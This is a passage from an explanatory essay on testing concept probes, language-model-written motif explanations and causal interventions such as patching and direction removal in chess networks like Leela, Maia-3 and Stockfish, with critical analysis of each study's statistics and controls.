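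Positions from a different distribution are a harder test, but the results are also harder to interpret because several things may change at once. *Chess-World-Model* deals with this by using three test sets of 10,000 games each: held-out human games, games of random legal moves, and random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The third set is included because different game lengths might explain why a model does worse on the random games.

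### Chess concepts in Chess960

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tests whether a network's concepts depend on familiar openings. It studies the 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search, using positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back rank into one of 960 starting arrangements. Players can't rely on memorised openings there, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply.

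The researchers chose six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 standard chess positions that experts had labelled. For Chess960 they built their own set of 240 positions, 40 per concept, from high-level games. Annotators rated above 2200 labelled them. The researchers then recorded activations at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers and tried three methods of detecting each concept:

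- a sparse concept vector, which is a direction along which positions with the concept lie further than positions without it;
- logistic regression, the usual linear probe for yes-or-no concepts;
- a small neural network that reads the activations for the whole input sequence.

The accuracies for logistic regression, in percent, were:

| Concept | Fitted and tested on standard chess | Fitted on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
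|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 77.0 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 77.2 | 70.4 | 62.9 |
| Centre control | 70.6 | 69.2 | 65.9 |
| Knight outposts | 79.6 | 67.9 | 58.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.9 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 81.8 | 72.6 | 70.4 |

Concept vectors did best, with up to 85.7% accuracy on standard chess, and the neural probe did worst. Every method detected every concept less accurately in Chess960. The researchers describe the drop as 10–20%, but in their results it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. Only 4 of the 18 drops exceed 10 points. Measured as a share of the original accuracy, the drops are 2% to 15%, which doesn't match the stated range either.

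The experiment can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts, because the drop may come from the probes. Knight outposts in standard chess tend to occur in certain pawn structures. A probe fitted on standard positions could learn to detect those structures and then fail in Chess960, even if the network represents outposts well in both games.

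Fitting new probes on Chess960 should fix that problem, but the linear probes did even worse. The new probes had very little data to learn from, though. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, five times over. Each fit had about 32 positive examples per concept, while the linear methods had to assign weights to 1,024 activations. The neural probes improved slightly when fitted on Chess960 but remained less accurate than on standard chess. The low scores may therefore be due to the small dataset as well as the network.

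The small dataset also makes the individual drops uncertain. If a test used 40 positions with a concept and 40 without it, an accuracy of 72% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Some overall drop is still likely, since accuracy fell for all six concepts. But different people chose and labelled the two sets of positions, so the Chess960 labels may simply be harder to predict.

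The study does not include a probe on the raw board or a probe on an untrained network, the baselines that could separate these explanations. If a probe on the raw board also lost eight points in Chess960, the likely cause would be the positions or their labels. If it lost nothing, the case against the network would be much stronger. The network plays much worse in Chess960, closer to amateur level according to the researchers. That fits their conclusion, but weaker play could have many causes besides a missing concept.

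The results by layer have a similar problem. With the linear methods, accuracy was about 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 and fell to 50–65% by layer 15. For pawn play in the centre, concept vectors fitted on standard chess correctly classified about 75% of the Chess960 positions at layer 2 and less than 50% at layer 15. The researchers say that the early layers think like humans and the late ones like aliens. But the early layers are also closest to the input, so probes there may be detecting concepts directly from the board position. The later decline may only mean that the network no longer needed the information or stored it differently, as with the Stockfish terms that faded in AlphaZero's later layers.

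Another possible shortcut comes from the activations used for the two linear methods, which were taken from the part of the input that encodes the network's chosen move. In positions that illustrate the advance of the a-, b- or c-pawns, the best move is often such an advance. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the move pushes one of these pawns, without any information about the strategic idea behind it.

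### Nearby negatives

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, language models explain why Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another, and the researchers test whether the ideas in the explanation hold in held-out positions. Each idea, called a motif, is a short Python function that takes a position and returns True or False. A motif is a yes-or-no concept like those used for probes, except that a language model writes its definition.

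The test starts from 100 positions in master games. In each, the best move gives the player an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns, or a winning chance of only about 57–61%. The alternative move loses the advantage. Stockfish continues the game from both moves for at least six half-moves until it reaches a quiet position, where neither king is in check and no piece is obviously about to be captured. From there, Stockfish branches into several continuations. The researchers keep 12 quiet positions that follow the best move and preserve its advantage (positives) and 12 that follow the alternative (negatives).

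The language model is given four positive and four negative positions, and the other eight of each are held out for testing. But all these positions descend from the same starting position, so they resemble each other much as positions from one game do. A motif can therefore pick out a pawn that happens to stand on a certain square in one branch and still classify most of the held-out positions correctly.

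The researchers therefore add eight nearby negatives, which they never show to the model. To make one, they follow a positive continuation almost to its end, then have the player with the advantage choose a weaker move that loses it. Stockfish plays the best reply. The resulting position differs from a positive one only in the last two half-moves, neither of which is a capture or a promotion, so the boards look almost the same.

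A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups:

$$\text{score} = \min(A_{\text{positive}},\, A_{\text{negative}},\, A_{\text{nearby}})$$

One motif from Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, checked whether White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. It fitted the examples that the model had seen. Suppose it was also right about all eight held-out positives and all eight negatives. It returned True on every nearby negative, where the right answer was False, so its score was

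$$\min\left(\tfrac{8}{8},\, \tfrac{8}{8},\, \tfrac{0}{8}\right) = 0.$$

An average would have given it 67%. The minimum is harsher, but it fits the purpose of the test, because the queens stood on the same squares when White's advantage had disappeared, so their placement can't explain the advantage. Other motifs failed in the same way, including one from Claude Opus 5 that required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook.

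### What the scores mean

When the researchers asked language models for motifs, most answers relied on such details. Their method, BinProp, first builds a collection of motifs that apply more widely. A language model proposes a motif, written as a function, and BinProp runs it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions from other games. Being ahead in material, for example, is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the difference exceeds one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with one it already has. After 100 proposals, it explains a move by choosing up to three motifs that fit the eight example positions and have a large difference.

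BinProp raised Fable 5's average score from 3.1% to 29.6% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 6.2% to 20.5%. All eight language models improved, by an average of 15.7 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the least, at 4.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 8.8). Every model also improved in Go and shogi. In draughts, seven models improved, but Fable 5 fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

The study gives no score for a meaningless motif, although one is easy to calculate. Consider a function that turns the board into an arbitrary number and returns True if the number is even. It has a 50% chance of being right about each position. If $X$ is its number of correct answers in a group of eight, its expected score is

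$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} P(X \ge k)^3 \approx 0.35.$$

The arbitrary function scores higher than BinProp's best average in chess because its errors are scattered, so it rarely gets a whole group wrong. A real motif tends to give the same answer on similar boards, so it can easily fail on all eight nearby negatives at once. A score of 29.6% therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5's motifs are worse than noise, but it isn't evidence on its own that they capture anything about chess. A method could raise its average by proposing functions that behave more erratically.

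Another experiment in the study makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. The researchers drew many sets of ten BinProp motifs and used each set as the features of a simple evaluation function. They checked how often the function agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Sets with higher generalisation scores agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Arbitrary functions would be useless for picking the better continuation. Still, including a few of them as a control in the main test would have taken almost no extra work.

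The results also suggest that the improvement comes from choosing motifs that fit the position in question, since motifs that were good in general were not enough. For four of the models, the researchers compared several ways of choosing motifs from the finished collections. Random choice among the motifs that fitted the example positions did about as well as BinProp's ranking. Choosing the motifs with the largest difference between winning and losing positions, without checking the examples, lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 from 17.8% to 1.6%.

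### What titled players preferred

Fifteen titled players, including three International Masters and nine FIDE Masters, compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, and the players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better for White or Black. They didn't know which method had produced each explanation or how it had scored.

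In 232 choices, the players preferred BinProp, the new method, 59.9% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes 50%, so we can't conclude from the survey that players prefer BinProp. The interval is wide because the choices aren't independent: each player answered many questions, and several players answered the same ones. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time.

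The researchers also point out that the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6% on questions where all players agreed. Much of this rise could come from selecting only these questions. Suppose each player independently prefers BinProp with a probability of 60%. Two players will both choose it 36% of the time and both reject it 16% of the time, so BinProp will be the choice in 69% of unanimous questions (36 out of 52). With three players, the figure is 77%, even though nobody's preference has become stronger. The interval for the unanimous questions, from 48.4% to 94.7%, also includes 50%.

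The score tests the Python functions, but the players judged text that another step of the pipeline had written from those functions, with a final rewrite by GPT-5.6 Sol. A motif can therefore generalise well and still lead to a clumsy explanation, or generalise poorly and lead to a well-written one. Even a clear preference among the players would have shown only that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful.

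### Right about the position, wrong about the engine

The researchers write that the score measures how well their motifs separate favourable positions from unfavourable ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". They calculate it using only a motif, 24 positions and the labels that Stockfish's evaluations assign to those positions. If another engine reached the same evaluations in a completely different way, every motif would get the same score for that engine.

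An explanation can generalise well and still be unfaithful. Suppose an engine evaluates positions only by counting material, and it prefers a move because its search finds that the move wins a pawn ten moves later. The move also traps the opponent's bishop behind its own pawns, which is why the opponent can't defend the pawn in time. The motif "the opponent has a bad bishop" might be right about all eight positives, seven of the eight negatives and seven of the eight nearby negatives, where the player has let the bishop out. It would score 87.5% and teach a human player something true about the position. But the engine chose the move because it wins a pawn, and nothing in the engine evaluates bad bishops.

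A faithful explanation can also fail to generalise. Given piles of 3 and 6 objects, the Wythoff network takes one from the larger pile because its table has an entry for that position. That explanation fully accounts for the move but applies to no other position. The golden-ratio rule would do far better in a held-out test, although the network never uses it. A faithful account of a chess network's mistake could also score badly, because the test rewards only motifs that separate good positions from bad ones.

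Looking inside a network didn't help an explanation in this test either. *Concept-Guided Chess Commentary*, an earlier method, bases its comments on concept probes of Leela's activations. With Fable 5 as the writer, it scored 5.1%, against 29.6% for BinProp, which uses no activations. This doesn't make the commentary more faithful than the motifs, because the test used Stockfish's moves and the probes were of Leela's activations. But a high score isn't evidence that an explanation has anything to do with a network's activations.

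We can learn more about an agent from a held-out test if the labels are the agent's own choices, especially in positions where it makes mistakes or disagrees with other strong players. An explanation can't predict when a network will overvalue its bishops just by being true of chess. But even a rule that predicts every choice can be wrong about how the agent makes it, as the golden-ratio rule is for the Wythoff network.

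## Does the agent use the concept to choose its move?

A good probe score doesn't show that the agent uses the concept to choose its move. Lovering and colleagues tested probes and play separately in Hex and left the causal link between the two to future work. Testing that link requires an intervention, such as the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board, in which researchers change some activations and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

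### Measuring the effect

In chess, the usual measure is the change in the log-odds of the correct move. If the policy gives that move a probability $p$, its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0. If an intervention lowers them by 1.88, the odds become $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.15$, and the probability falls to 0.15/1.15, or 13%. The same drop takes a move from 99% to 94%, or from 5% to 0.8%. Equal drops in log-odds can have different effects on which move the agent chooses. A move with a probability of 5% is rarely the policy's first choice, so lowering that probability to 0.8% usually doesn't change the choice.

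### Removing a direction

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. Let $\hat{w}$ be that direction, scaled to length 1. Removing it from the activations $z$ gives

$$z' = z - (z \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

and the old probe now returns the same answer for every position.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $z = (2, 1)$, and the probe direction is $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $z \cdot \hat{w} = 2$, and removing the direction leaves $z' = z - 2\hat{w} = (0.8, -0.6)$. If the later layers add the two activations to get the log-odds of the correct move, the removal lowers the log-odds from 3 to 0.2 and the move's probability from 95% to 55%.

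Removing anything from a network may do some damage, so the test needs random directions as a control. In this example, removing the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ leaves $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the log-odds fall only to 2.8. This comparison favors the probe's direction, because removing that direction took away a component of length 2, while the control took away one of length 1. A fair control removes about as much as the probe's direction does. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a study of small sequence models, therefore also used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction (within 20%).

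### Activation patching

Patching replaces activations with others that the network has produced itself, in four steps:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the log-odds of the correct move.
2. Run it on a corrupted position, with a small change that makes this move bad, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but at one layer and on one square, insert the saved activations.
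4. Let the remaining layers run and record the log-odds again.

Suppose the log-odds of the move are 1.5 on the original position (82%) and −2.5 on the corrupted one (8%). If patching one square at one layer raises them to −0.5 (38%), that square held information there that the network needed for the move. As a control, researchers patch other squares in the same way. They can also patch the output of one attention head and compare the effect with that of patching other heads.

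Patching detects only the effects of what differs between the two positions. If both contain the same bishop pair, the patch leaves it in place, so the experiment can't show whether the agent uses it to choose its move.

### Cutting one attention link

In a transformer like Leela's, attention heads carry information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much of one square's information it adds to the other's. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights, and researchers can set a single weight to zero.

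For example, a head might add information from h4 to g6 with a weight of 0.5 and from e5 to g6 with a weight of 0.3. Cutting the link from h4 removes the first contribution and leaves the second. If the log-odds of the correct move then fall from 1 to −0.5, its probability drops from 73% to 38%. The natural controls are cutting other links in the same head, or links from the same square in other heads.

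### Does Leela look ahead?

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues used these methods in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* to test whether Leela's policy network looks ahead without any search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights. It scores each move using only the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that it also stores information about future moves on the squares where those moves start and land.

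They needed positions in which looking ahead would help, so they started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has one winning move and a known best continuation. They count each player's moves separately, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. A puzzle stayed in the dataset only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller network, with 390,000 weights, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
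- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one expected line.

This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

The changes used to corrupt the positions also had to be subtle. A program tried a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn, and kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the correct move to less than 10% but hardly lowered the smaller network's. From these it chose the change that altered the smaller network's policy least. Adding a pawn that attacks the landing square would usually be rejected, because even a weak network's policy responds to that.

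At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. As a control, the researchers patched the other squares one at a time and took the largest effect in each puzzle. This averaged only 0.55, even though taking the largest of 61 effects biases the control upward. They left out the corrupted square, which had large effects in early layers because the corruption starts on that square, and the first move's landing square, which had large effects in late layers because the policy head reads from it.

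### The link from the third move to the first

If the third move influences the choice of the first, information has to travel between their squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first's.

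Cutting this one link, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links all at once had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles, cutting the one link lowered the log-odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only way future moves affect the policy.

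The researchers also found heads whose links follow the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads could help work out what a piece would do after its next move. In the example, the rook heads could carry the information that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. To test this, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and cut every link out of that move's landing square except the one back to its starting square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

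Finally, they fitted a probe to predict where the third move lands. It gives each square $y$ a probability

$$\Pr(t_3 = y) \propto \exp\left(z_y^{\top} U^{\top} V z_{t_1}\right)$$

where $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, $z_y$ holds the activations on square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are fitted weights. L12H12 computes its own weights in a similar way. The probe was right in 92% of the held-out puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of Leela. The smaller network, which knows some chess but can't solve these puzzles, would have made a more demanding baseline.

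### What the puzzles leave open

The filters favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, all the effects were weaker, and cutting the link in L12H12 had less effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links. The evidence for that link therefore comes mostly from sacrifices.

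Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they don't describe the algorithm it uses. They studied only one line of play per puzzle, so their results can't show whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

Cruz (2025) examined longer lines and alternative moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a "123" puzzle, all three land on different squares. Head L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, where patching it lowered the log-odds by 0.73. No single head had a strong effect in 123 puzzles.

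Results for the fifth move varied similarly. Patching its landing square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles. Probes for the seventh move were inaccurate but still did better than probes on a random network. L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in longer lines without checkmate. Explaining Leela's play only as "looking ahead" leaves out these differences.

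Cruz also found a possible case of information that the network encodes but doesn't use directly. Probes could partly decode where the opponent's replies would land, but patching those squares had no significant effect unless one of the player's own moves also landed there. He cautions that patching may miss indirect effects.

To study alternatives, he selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, each of which Leela gave a probability of about 50%. Patching the landing square of B's third move often raised the odds of playing A. This suggests that the continuation of B supports B, but the network could produce the same result without comparing the two lines. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, lowering the score of B makes A more likely. If the score of B drops by 1 and the score of A stays the same, A rises from 50% to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%.

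Cruz concludes that he can't tell whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The LessWrong post *evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural* disputes the look-ahead claim and suggests looking for what chess players call calculation, or making moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position. None of the interventions shows that Leela represents and evaluates the whole position after the third move.

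### When the network abandons the solution

Both studies of look-ahead relied mainly on puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined puzzles in which Leela finds the solution partway through the network but then chooses another move.

To see which move the network would choose after each layer, the researchers fed that layer's activations to the policy head and left out what the later layers would have added. The resulting policies increase in strength from 609 Elo after the first layer to 2268 for the full network. In some puzzles, which the researchers call "forgotten", an intermediate policy chose the right move but the final policy did not.

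Using filters like those of the 2024 study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one. In 97.0%, Leela's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose.

Leela still seems to look ahead in these positions, so the tests don't support failed look-ahead as the reason it misses the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect here too, and probes predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the link in L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In one of them, the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The link affected the policy in that puzzle, but Leela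 would have played a move other than the correct one with or without it.

A mechanism can therefore pass every test in the 2024 study without determining the move. Leela's network did look ahead, but it would be wrong to say that this is why it chose the quiet move. Researchers can detect such cases by measuring how often an intervention changes the chosen move, as well as how much it changes the log-odds.

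### What overrides the solution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. For a concept $c$, such as king safety, they measured the preference of each layer's policy as

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ according to layer $\ell$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that adds 10 centipawns of king safety and 30% to one that costs 20, its preference is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 centipawn. The concepts came from Stockfish 8. In late layers, the preference for the player's own king safety rose, as did the preference for reducing the opponent's threats.

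The researchers then changed the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the policy. On 10,000 general puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random changes of the same size helped much less. On the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the best version of the change recovered 71.7%.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but the 71.7% figure probably overstates its role. With the same change, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than stop the network from overriding solutions it had already found. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so favouring aggressive moves may help even when the network has not worked out the solution. The change also made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved, compared with 519 it newly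 solved.

Leela's policy is trained to match the search's visit counts, so the researchers checked whether those counts also favor abandoning these moves. They ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average, so the final policy is mistaken by that standard too. In play, a long enough search recovers the right move, but it takes more simulations than it would with the policy from the layer before last.

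### Entangled concepts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Leela avoids a move because it would leave the queen pinned to the king. The ideal test would change only the pin, but moving the attacking rook also ends the threat to the queen, moving the king changes its safety, and moving the queen changes which squares it controls. McGrath and colleagues also use a pinned queen to illustrate how concepts are entangled.

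Intervening on activations avoids the need for an impossible position, but removing one concept can still weaken another. Suppose the network stores "the queen is pinned" along a unit vector $\hat{u}$ and "the queen is under attack" along a unit vector $\hat{v}$, with $\hat{u} \cdot \hat{v} = 0.8$. If the activation vector is $\hat{v}$, removing its component along $\hat{u}$ leaves $\hat{v} - 0.8\hat{u}$, and the reading along $\hat{v}$ falls from 1 to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the policy changes, the cause may be the lost information about the attack.

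A partial remedy is to change the related facts separately and compare the results. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this for forks that attack the king and queen at once. He edited each position so that the same move gave only a check, attacked only the queen, or attacked two other pieces. For example, he moved the enemy king to a nearby safe square, keeping the position legal. The edits still moved a piece, so they can't isolate the fork perfectly, but they show which parts of the effect also occur without it.

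Litman tested Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. He removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change in the score of the forking move, at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of their effects, moved 0.86 layers deeper for knight forks, 0.40 for checks alone, and 0.34 for attacks on the queen alone. The network's best alternative moves also shifted by 0.29, which leaves little that is specific to checks or queen attacks and much more that is specific to forks.

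The same experiment suggests that a head's role can change with rating. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, but the effects of two deeper heads on knight forks grew four- to eightfold, reaching 30% of the total by 2500. Even though the network's weights stayed the same, a finding about which heads it uses for forks at 1000 may not hold at 2500.

### States that no position produces

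Interventions can also put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. Jenner and colleagues discarded illegal positions when they made their corrupted boards, but patching still combines one square's activations from one position with 63 squares' activations from another. That combination may not arise from any real board. The network's response could then reflect how it handles unnatural activations rather than how it chooses moves.

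Matched controls are the main reply. Patching one of the other squares creates the same kind of mixture, and cutting 4,095 links is more drastic than cutting one. If strange activations alone caused the damage, these controls should have done about as much harm. The controls can't rule out a special sensitivity at the third move's square, but they make general damage an unlikely explanation.

The reply is weaker for large changes. The change that recovered most forgotten puzzles was half as long as a typical activation vector at that layer. Random changes of that size show that size alone doesn't solve puzzles, but they don't show that Leela ever makes such a change itself.

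An intervention can produce the predicted result for the wrong reason. As Jiang notes, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a few directions can act through a normally dormant pathway, and the output then changes as if the concept had changed.

It helps to predict a specific new output as well as a loss of performance. General damage to the network can easily make a correct move less likely, but it rarely makes all the legal moves of an edited Othello board more likely. Cruz's experiment with two lines falls between a test that predicts only a loss and one that predicts a specific new output, because it tested a prediction about which move should become more likely, but there was only one serious candidate.

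### Refitting the probe

A concept can still be decoded from a layer after a probe's direction is removed. Jiang tested this by fitting a new probe to the changed activations. In one model, accuracy was 100% before and after the removal; in another, it went from 98.7% to 98.8%. When one direction was removed, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the old one's in 58 of 60 runs.

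Removing the direction a probe finds may not show whether the concept is necessary, because the layer may store the same information elsewhere. Suppose a layer stores the answer $y$ twice, as $z = (y, y)$, and the first probe reads the first copy. Removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. If the later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though the information is still there. If they use the second, the model works as before, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the information.

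Jiang instead removes one direction, fits a new probe, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing or the number of directions reaches a limit. As a control, he removes the same number of random directions. His main models had 128 activations per layer and learned tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, or whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of 1s so far (parity). The table shows what share of a transformer's accuracy above guessing each removal eliminated.

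| Task | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Parity | 32 | 51.6% | 0.0% |
| Parity | about 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |

On parity, removing a single direction had lowered the models' performance by at most 4.9%, so under the standard test they would have seemed to hardly use the information. The bracket task shows why the control has to remove as many directions as the test does. Removing 100 random directions there does so much damage that the result from removing 32 is more informative.

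The longer procedure didn't fully erase parity. After about 96 removals, a new probe could still detect it 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In one run of another model, 23 removals reduced the probe to guessing, but the model still solved the task. The model may not have needed the information at that layer, or it may have used a non-linear form that linear probes can't read.

Jiang's check is easy to apply to chess, although his models don't play games. The Leela interventions replaced everything on a square or cut a link, so a second copy of the third move could remain on other squares. Fitting a new third-move probe to the activations after the intervention would show whether one did. If so, a small effect on the policy wouldn't rule out that Leela used the third move.

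### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction is one way to test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm, such as "consider the reply, then the next move, then choose". Researchers look for a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. To test a variable such as "the third move lands on h4", they map the activations into new coordinates, replace the coordinates assigned to that variable with their values from another board position, and map the result back. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then outputs what the algorithm predicts.

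Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network fits any algorithm. If every position produces different activations, a powerful mapping can recover the position from them, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and return whatever activations make the network give the predicted answer. A perfect score would then be due to the mapping and wouldn't show that the network uses the algorithm.

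Their experiments show this can happen in practice. In one task, a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The mappings reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The researchers also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task.

The standard reply is to allow only linear mappings, for which the result doesn't hold. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Insisting on linear mappings may therefore miss a real algorithm, but allowing any mapping can find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a mapping to allow. They did find that the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as training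 progressed. This suggests fitting mappings of the same complexity to trained and random networks, which would show how much of the score is due to training.

The objection applies less to the patching of Leela, because the researchers didn't fit a mapping. The squares and attention links are parts of the network's design, and anyone can patch the same square or cut the same link. The researchers did choose L12H12 after testing 360 heads, but choosing a head allows far less freedom than fitting an arbitrary function of all the activations. The third-move probe does have fitted weights, so the 15% accuracy on the untrained copy matters more for that result.

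## Does the concept matter to how well the agent plays?

To measure how many more games an agent would lose without a concept, researchers have to take the concept away and let the agent play. An intervention that changes the odds of a move in a puzzle doesn't measure this. Pálsson and Björnsson ran such a test with Stockfish by hiding one concept at a time from its evaluation network during training. Researchers can also predict an agent's evaluations from concepts and look at the weight each concept gets, which takes less work and needs no games.

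### Hiding a concept from Stockfish

Since version 12, Stockfish has scored positions with a small neural network. This network outputs only an evaluation, whereas AlphaZero's also outputs move probabilities. Every position passes through the same first layer and then through one of eight sub-networks, depending on how many pieces are left.

Pálsson and Björnsson trained Stockfish 15.1's network from scratch on positions generated by Leela, in batches of 16,384. To hide the bishop pair from a network, they made the training program skip every position in which exactly one side had the pair and draw another, which kept the batches the same size as the regular network's. Pálsson (2024) reports in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* that each training run took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

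The six concepts had to be fairly uncommon, so skipping positions that contained one always removed less than 14% of the dataset. Each concept also had to be able to disappear again during a game, because otherwise hiding it would have removed whole endgames and everything else that happens in them. One of the six, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, was deliberately irrelevant.

Each restricted version of Stockfish then played 9,000 games against the regular version, 3,000 at each of the search depths 14, 15 and 16.

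| Hidden concept | True when | Score against regular version | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | only one side has a queen | 45.51% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | only one side has two bishops | 46.91% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | only one side has two rooks | 48.33% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair advantage | only one side has two knights | 48.57% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | each side has one bishop, on different colours | 49.04% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
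| Five dark-square pawns | exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.74% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The loss for the dark-square pawns is within error of zero, and the difference between rooks and knights is too small to rank them. The loss for the bishop pair is about twice the loss for the knight pair, which agrees with the usual view among chess players.

The dark-square pawns also serve as a control, showing that skipping some positions and training a new network need not weaken the engine. But this is only one control, and the margins in the table account for luck in the games but not in training. Two networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights would probably also differ by some Elo. A second regular network in the tournament would have shown how much. Without one, the 6.7 points for opposite-coloured bishops are hard to interpret.

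### What the missing positions taught

A loss of 31.6 Elo for the queen advantage is surprisingly small. An engine with no information about a queen's value would lose almost every game, but this one scored 45.5% against the regular version.

Pálsson and Björnsson examined what the networks had learned by fitting a weighted sum of piece differences to each network's evaluation $f(x)$:

$$w_P\,\Delta P + w_N\,\Delta N + w_B\,\Delta B + w_R\,\Delta R + w_Q\,\Delta Q \approx f(x)$$

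Here $\Delta Q$ is the difference in the number of queens, and $w_Q/w_P$ is the value of a queen in pawns. In the network that had never been trained on a queen advantage, the queen was worth only about half a pawn less than normal. The network had therefore learned most of the queen's value from other positions, perhaps those with two queens against one.

The Elo loss thus measures only what the network would learn from the hidden positions that it can't infer from the rest, not the full value of knowing the concept. A small loss can mean that the concept hardly matters, or that it matters a lot but is easy to infer.

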